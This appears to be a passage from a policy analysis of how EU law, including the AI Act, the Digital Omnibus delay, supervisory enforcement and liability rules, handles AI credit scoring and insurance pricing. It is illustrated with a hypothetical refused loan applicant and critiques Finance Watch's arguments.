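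EIOPA has pushed in the opposite direction from Finance Watch on the high-risk list. In its *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), published on 14 April, EIOPA asked for two amendments, which are reproduced in *EIOPA* (2026), an Italian law firm note by Focus Team Assicurazioni. One would let the three European financial supervisory authorities contribute to guidelines on the Act. The other would remove from point 5(c) any life or health insurance system that relies solely on generalised linear or additive models under human supervision. In these statistical models, which include logistic regression, an analyst can see how each factor changes the result. EIOPA also argued that insurance law already deals with several of the risks, according to A&L Goodbody's *Financial services regulation and compliance* (2026).

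The letter is a non-binding request. The AAE (2026), which represents Europe's actuaries, supported it, arguing that insurers have used such models reliably for decades, that people can understand and challenge them, and that supervisors should spend their time on less familiar systems. This answers the complaint about black boxes well but is weaker on unfairness, because an insurer using a perfectly readable model can still charge more in postcodes where an ethnic minority lives, or charge Ben €700. Readability makes such a problem easier to find, but someone still has to look for it, as the high-risk duties would require.

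### The Digital Omnibus

The EU was postponing the duties for uses already on the list while Finance Watch was asking for more to be added. On 19 November 2025, the Commission published its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the package included the changes to the AI Act.

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and guidelines were available, but no later than 2 December 2027. Insurance Europe called the postponement "very welcome" in *Digital omnibus supporting innovation and consumer protection in the insurance sector*, but doubted that it would become law in time. On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates instead, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial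 Intelligence Act*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties had been due to start.

The new starting date for credit assessment and the other uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The later date of 2 August 2028 applies to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

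The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the extra time by the late arrival of standards and of the national bodies meant to enforce the rules, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research. Clancy reported that banks welcomed the extra time.

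Finance Watch had urged legislators in July 2025 not to delay the Act, and Norwood described the package as "de-regulation rather than filling the gaps". The delay harms consumers by giving lenders 16 more months to install scoring models under the exemption for systems already in service. For now, a person refused an ordinary loan gets more help from the new credit directive than from the AI Act's high-risk rules. This fits Parliament's argument that sectoral law can fill the gap, but the directive is one of only two laws that Finance Watch cites as exceptions.

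Two smaller changes affect the unlisted uses. The first weakens one of the few duties that applied to systems such as car insurance pricing. Companies used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The second change extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. It used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, and now also covers other AI systems and deployers, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. A car insurer could therefore use data on ethnic origin to check whether its postcode prices discriminate. This fills a small part of the gap, but the insurer is not required to check.

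Norwood says that the separate proposals on the GDPR would let companies process personal data "freely" to train AI without consent. Norwood is right about consent, but "freely" is an overstatement. The Commission proposed letting companies rely on their legitimate interests, a legal ground that the GDPR already recognises, if they apply safeguards and give people an unconditional right to object.

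Another proposed change, to Article 22 of the GDPR, matters more to someone whose application a computer has rejected. A fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make such decisions easier to justify. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention. The regulation adopted in July 2026 amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on civil aviation and machinery, but not the GDPR.

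## Opaque models, supervision and liability

Finance Watch's deeper worry is that new entries in Annex III and new clauses in old directives would do little good if nobody could understand how AI systems reach their outputs. In its 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), it argues that "the very nature of AI" is at odds with the principles of financial regulation, and refers readers to Philipponnat's March 2025 report for details.

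According to the response, AI draws conclusions from correlations across many past cases, whereas finance and its regulation depend on establishing a cause in every individual case. Unless the cause is known, nobody can say why something happened or who should answer for it. AI models are also black boxes, whose outputs people cannot analyse. This makes human intervention "impractical, if not impossible", and undermines accountability, responsibility and transparency. The summary of the 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, calls such intervention simply "impossible".

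### Correlation and causation

The first premise is broadly true of machine learning, but it is equally true of tools that financial firms used long before. An actuary who prices life insurance knows how many 50-year-old smokers die each year, but not which of them will. Traditional credit scores work the same way. EU capital rules let banks estimate the chance of default from the past default rates of similar borrowers. Financial regulation therefore does not require firms to identify a cause in every individual case.

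EU law sometimes forbids firms to act on a correlation. Since December 2012, insurers have had to charge men and women the same premiums, even where sex predicts claims. But that ban concerns only one trait and comes from equality law, not from a general rule that prices must be based on causal factors.

The law often requires a reason for a decision, and here Finance Watch's response conflates whether a short address history makes people default with whether it made a particular lender refuse a particular applicant. A lender seldom knows the answer to the first question. The second is about the model, and an analyst can often answer it even if the model has learned only correlations. In a logistic regression, the analyst can work out the answer from the weights. The explanation rights in the new credit directive and the Court of Justice's rulings concern the second question.

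Correlations can also stop holding, which is a more practical worry. Aura Causal Systems, which also responded to the FSB, asked it to add causality to its principles because models trained only on historical correlation "will fail under regime change". The company's name suggests it has a commercial interest in this change. A model fitted when interest rates were near zero may misjudge borrowers who have to pay 5%. Old scorecards have this weakness too, though a correlation that no longer holds is easier to find among ten inputs than among a thousand.

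### What explanations can do

Finance Watch describes AI technologies in general as black boxes, whose outputs it says are "by definition" beyond human analysis. This is too broad, because the Act's definition of AI probably includes logistic regression and also covers decision trees small enough for a loan officer to draw on a sheet of paper.

The claim is much closer to the truth for large neural networks. Denis Beau, designated chairman of the French banking and insurance supervisor (ACPR), wrote in *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (2025) that it is often "difficult, if not impossible" to explain certain results, although some tools help.

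A hypothetical loan application shows how such a tool can help and mislead. Clara applies for €15,000 from a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 12%. The lender's model estimates her risk at 25% because her file shows both a short address history and a recent change of job. With only one of these, or neither, the estimate would be 5%.

Shapley values, a common explanation method, add the facts in every possible order and average the effect of each. In either order, the first fact changes nothing and the second adds 20 percentage points, so each fact's effect averages 10 points.

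Clara has lived in the same flat for nine years, so her address record is wrong. Correcting it would lower her risk to 5%, and she would get the loan. From the explanation, though, she might conclude that her risk would fall only to 15%, which is still too high. The 10 points are correct as an average but don't show the effect of correcting her record. Running the model again with the right address would show it, even if nobody understood the model's inner workings.

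Real models have many more inputs, which often overlap, and two explanation methods can rank the same inputs differently. Even an accurate explanation shows Clara only how the model behaves, not whether it is fair to count a change of job against her.

Beau points out that different people need different explanations. Staff need to know a system's limits well enough that they neither distrust it nor trust it blindly, auditors need technical detail, and customers need the reason for a decision. For audits, the ACPR (2020) suggested examining the code and data, and testing the model from outside by comparing it with a rival model and running it on benchmark data. An auditor can find errors and bias in a black box this way, but cannot always give a faithful reason for a single output, such as a refusal, and Finance Watch cares most about those reasons.

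### If nobody can intervene

If human intervention really were impossible, high-risk status could not solve the problem, because it relies partly on human oversight. Extending that status to car insurance would give insurers with opaque models a duty they could not fulfil. Firms using such models could not honour the proposed right to human review either. The logical remedy would be to ban these models from decisions about consumers, but Norwood does not recommend this.

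The argument is more convincing in a weaker form. Finance Watch also warns of what could happen "without robust explainability requirements", which implies that firms could meet such requirements. On this reading, if nobody can oversee a model, high-risk status would force its provider to improve it or choose a simpler one. A human reviewer could also decide Clara's application from her payslips and tenancy agreement without understanding the model, but may defer to its score after seeing it.

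The duty to examine data for bias does not depend on explaining individual decisions either, but it is hard to carry out well. Beau notes that removing protected traits from a model does not make it harmless, and that lenders and insurers routinely sort customers. Someone has to decide which differences in treatment are acceptable. The ACPR consulted on a discussion paper about this until the end of September 2026, according to a speech by Beau (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*.

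### Who enforces the Act

Under Article 74(6) of the AI Act, the authority that supervises a financial firm also enforces the rules on high-risk systems directly connected with the firm's financial services. A country may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. One bank can have two enforcers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that in Germany, the financial supervisor BaFin is typically responsible for a bank's AI in lending, while the Federal Network Agency oversees AI in its human resources department.

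Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, according to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). BaFin is starting with the bans, the transparency rules and staff training, and will turn to high-risk systems in December 2027, according to PYMNTS's *German Financial Regulator BaFin to Monitor Banks’ AI Use* (2026). It plans to examine a sample of the applications that many firms use in especially relevant areas. "What the AI Act mandates is not supervision; it is monitoring," BaFin's Jens Obermöller said, as quoted by Retail Banker International. Sampling widely used systems should catch errors that affect many people, but could miss an unusual model at a small lender for years.

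Boguslawski and Coyle (2026) reported in *German banks and insurers warned to avoid AI shortcomings* that BaFin can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover in extreme cases. Under the Act, that maximum applies only to banned practices. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties are capped at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

France has been slower. In September 2025 its economy ministry published a plan to share enforcement among 17 authorities, but the bill that went to Parliament no longer contained the designations. France had still not designated any authorities more than five months after the deadline of 2 August 2025, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an article on AI-Regulation.com. Beau wrote in November 2025 that the ACPR expected to be designated for finance. By September 2026 he was saying it would oversee high-risk systems from December 2027.

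In Sweden, a government inquiry proposed the financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, which supports the idea. The government has proposed extra funding and intends to assign it the role, according to Colliander (2026), in *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI*. (The article says that the high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus had already postponed them.)

The postponement gives slower countries time to prepare for the high-risk duties, but the bans and the chatbot disclosure rule apply now and need an enforcer.

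### Whether supervisors can keep up

Finance Watch warned in March 2025 that supervisors were struggling to keep pace with the firms they oversee. Supervisors have conceded much of this. Beau admitted that AI algorithms in finance are subject to banking and insurance law but in practice are "not subject to very comprehensive oversight". An ACPR survey in 2025 found that almost all French banks and insurers already used AI. European Central Bank (ECB) president Christine Lagarde said in autumn 2026 that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

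Beau also agrees that the high-risk list is "fairly limited" in finance and omits uses that could pose significant risks, including car and home insurance. But he doesn't conclude that legislators should lengthen it. The ACPR already supervises those uses under sectoral law, whose principles he considers very similar to the Act's requirements, and it wants to check listed and unlisted systems in much the same way.

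The ACPR has set up a task force to prepare for its new role, and Beau expects the authority to need outside help from research institutes, private specialists and a pool of experts shared with other French authorities. It has some relevant experience, as its staff use a tool called LUCIA during inspections to test banks' models for detecting money laundering on large volumes of transactions.

Supervisors' shortage of expertise is an awkward argument for a longer high-risk list, because they would have many more systems to supervise. Finance Watch could answer that high-risk status makes each system easier to check, since the provider must document it and the system must keep logs. That is plausible for a pricing model, but the paperwork for thousands of minor chatbots could distract supervisors from more important systems.

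### Dependence on a few suppliers

The March 2025 report also warned that financial firms increasingly depend on "unregulated external systems", and that a handful of AI companies control critical models and infrastructure. "Unregulated" was an exaggeration, because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has governed how financial firms manage technology risk since January 2025 and lets European supervisors oversee suppliers they designate as critical. Beau calls DORA robust but doubts that the present framework is enough for the most advanced AI models, whose own designers struggle to control the dangers.

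The ECB has come close to Finance Watch's position on concentration. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, says that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk. A special feature in the same issue, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), examines the problem in more detail. *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026), a news report on the feature, says that firms can face shared risks even when they use the same technology for different tasks. For example, a bank that scores borrowers and a fund that picks shares could both be in trouble if the same model fails.

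The ECB feature calls for better data on AI use, stronger oversight of critical providers and changes to supervisors' capabilities. It also lists expected benefits of AI, such as better assessment of borrowers. Its case for action is based on shared dependence and does not rely on the claim that AI is incompatible with financial regulation, so it is easier to defend than Finance Watch's.

Concentration can also hurt individuals. If ten lenders buy scores from one company and its file on an applicant is wrong, all ten may refuse her a loan. High-risk status might lead the company to find the error sooner, but it would not reduce the number of lenders that depend on the company. Reducing that number would take supervision of the supplier or competition policy.

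### Voluntary practices and binding standards

The FSB's consultation proposed 12 principles of governance and risk management for financial firms that adopt AI, according to the Spanish research foundation Funcas (2026). Finance Watch welcomes them but wants the FSB to go beyond voluntary practice because AI capabilities are growing so quickly. It wants the FSB to work with national authorities on regulatory and supervisory standards, which FSB members would then put into law.

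Rapid change can also be a reason to prefer guidance to legislation, because supervisors can revise guidance much faster. Legislators took years to agree on the AI Act, then postponed its main duties for finance before they applied. Finance Watch makes a better point when it argues that firms can ignore voluntary guidance if following it would cost money. A binding rule that firms must be able to explain decisions to customers, whatever technology they use, would avoid much of the problem of outdated law.

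The response would be more persuasive if it said where the 12 principles fall short. Finance Watch answered only two of the FSB's eight questions and left blank the one on whether the practices are comprehensive and clear. The demand also matters less in the EU, where DORA, the AI Act and the new credit directive are already binding, than in countries without such laws.

### Compensation for a refused loan

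If BaFin or the ACPR fined Clara's lender, she would get none of the money. The AI Act lets her complain to the authority and, once the high-risk rules apply, ask for an explanation, but it gives her no right to damages. If she borrows elsewhere at 12% instead of 7%, she pays about €37 more a month over five years, or €2,200 in total.

In an ordinary claim for damages, Clara would usually have to prove that the lender was at fault, that she lost money and that the fault caused the loss, but she can't see the model or its logs. Norwood therefore wants an EU liability regime that reverses the burden of proof in favour of the individual. The March 2025 demand was to hold "providers of AI-powered services accountable" for damage caused by an AI system's output, which could mean liability without fault.

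Norwood cites the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, as a model. According to *AI Liability*, a brief by the think tank cep, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but only where necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. Clara would generally still have had to prove the fault, and that the refusal had cost her money. National law would have decided whether purely financial loss counted. A full reversal of the burden of proof would therefore go further than the directive.

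The Commission withdrew the proposal on 11 February 2025, according to Financier Worldwide's *Risks and responsibilities*, leaving AI subject to product liability law and ordinary national rules. Two weeks later the think tank CEPS (2025) argued for reversing the burden of proof, with the most help going to victims of higher-risk systems. Under such a scheme, the length of the high-risk list would affect victims' chances of compensation as well as companies' compliance duties.

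The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people only for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data. Under its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability, so Clara would get nothing. The directive contains the kind of help she needs, including disclosure of evidence and presumptions in technically complex cases, but only for people who suffer the kinds of damage it covers, such as a kitchen fire caused by an AI-controlled heater.

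Clara's best route is probably Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers financial loss. The wrong address may breach the duty to keep personal data accurate. She would have to prove the breach, the loss and the link between them, and the company could escape liability only by proving that it was not responsible. Norwood correctly lists the lack of AI-specific liability rules as a gap, but does not mention that existing law partly reverses the burden of proof in this way. EU law on racial discrimination also shifts the burden to the defendant once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination.

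The gap is widest where the data are accurate but the model is poor. If the model overestimates the risk of lending to people who change jobs, Clara may have no claim, since lenders are generally free to refuse loans. Reversing the burden of proof would not help her unless lenders also owed applicants a legal duty to assess them competently.

### Objections to reversing the burden

Reversing the burden of proof looks fair in Clara's case, because the lender can rerun the model with the right address and she cannot. It is less clearly fair when the dispute is about the model itself. If Finance Watch is right that nobody can explain a black box, the lender can't either, and might lose even when it had done nothing wrong. That legal risk would push lenders towards models they can explain, but it could also lead them to charge more to cover it.

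A lender that bought the model may know little more about it than Clara does, because the software company holds much of the evidence. CEPS wants joint liability so that claims don't fall only on deployers and other European companies further down the supply chain. Without it, a small lender could have to pay for a large supplier's mistake.

A special rule for AI would also treat similar victims differently. If a clerk misread Clara's address, she would suffer the same loss but carry the ordinary burden of proof. The difference is defensible to the extent that a court can question a clerk, which is a good reason to reverse the burden only for systems whose decisions the company cannot explain.

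Even if the burden of proof were reversed, few people would go to court over €2,200. The reversal would matter most in collective actions, where a consumer organisation could make one argument about a model on behalf of thousands of rejected applicants.
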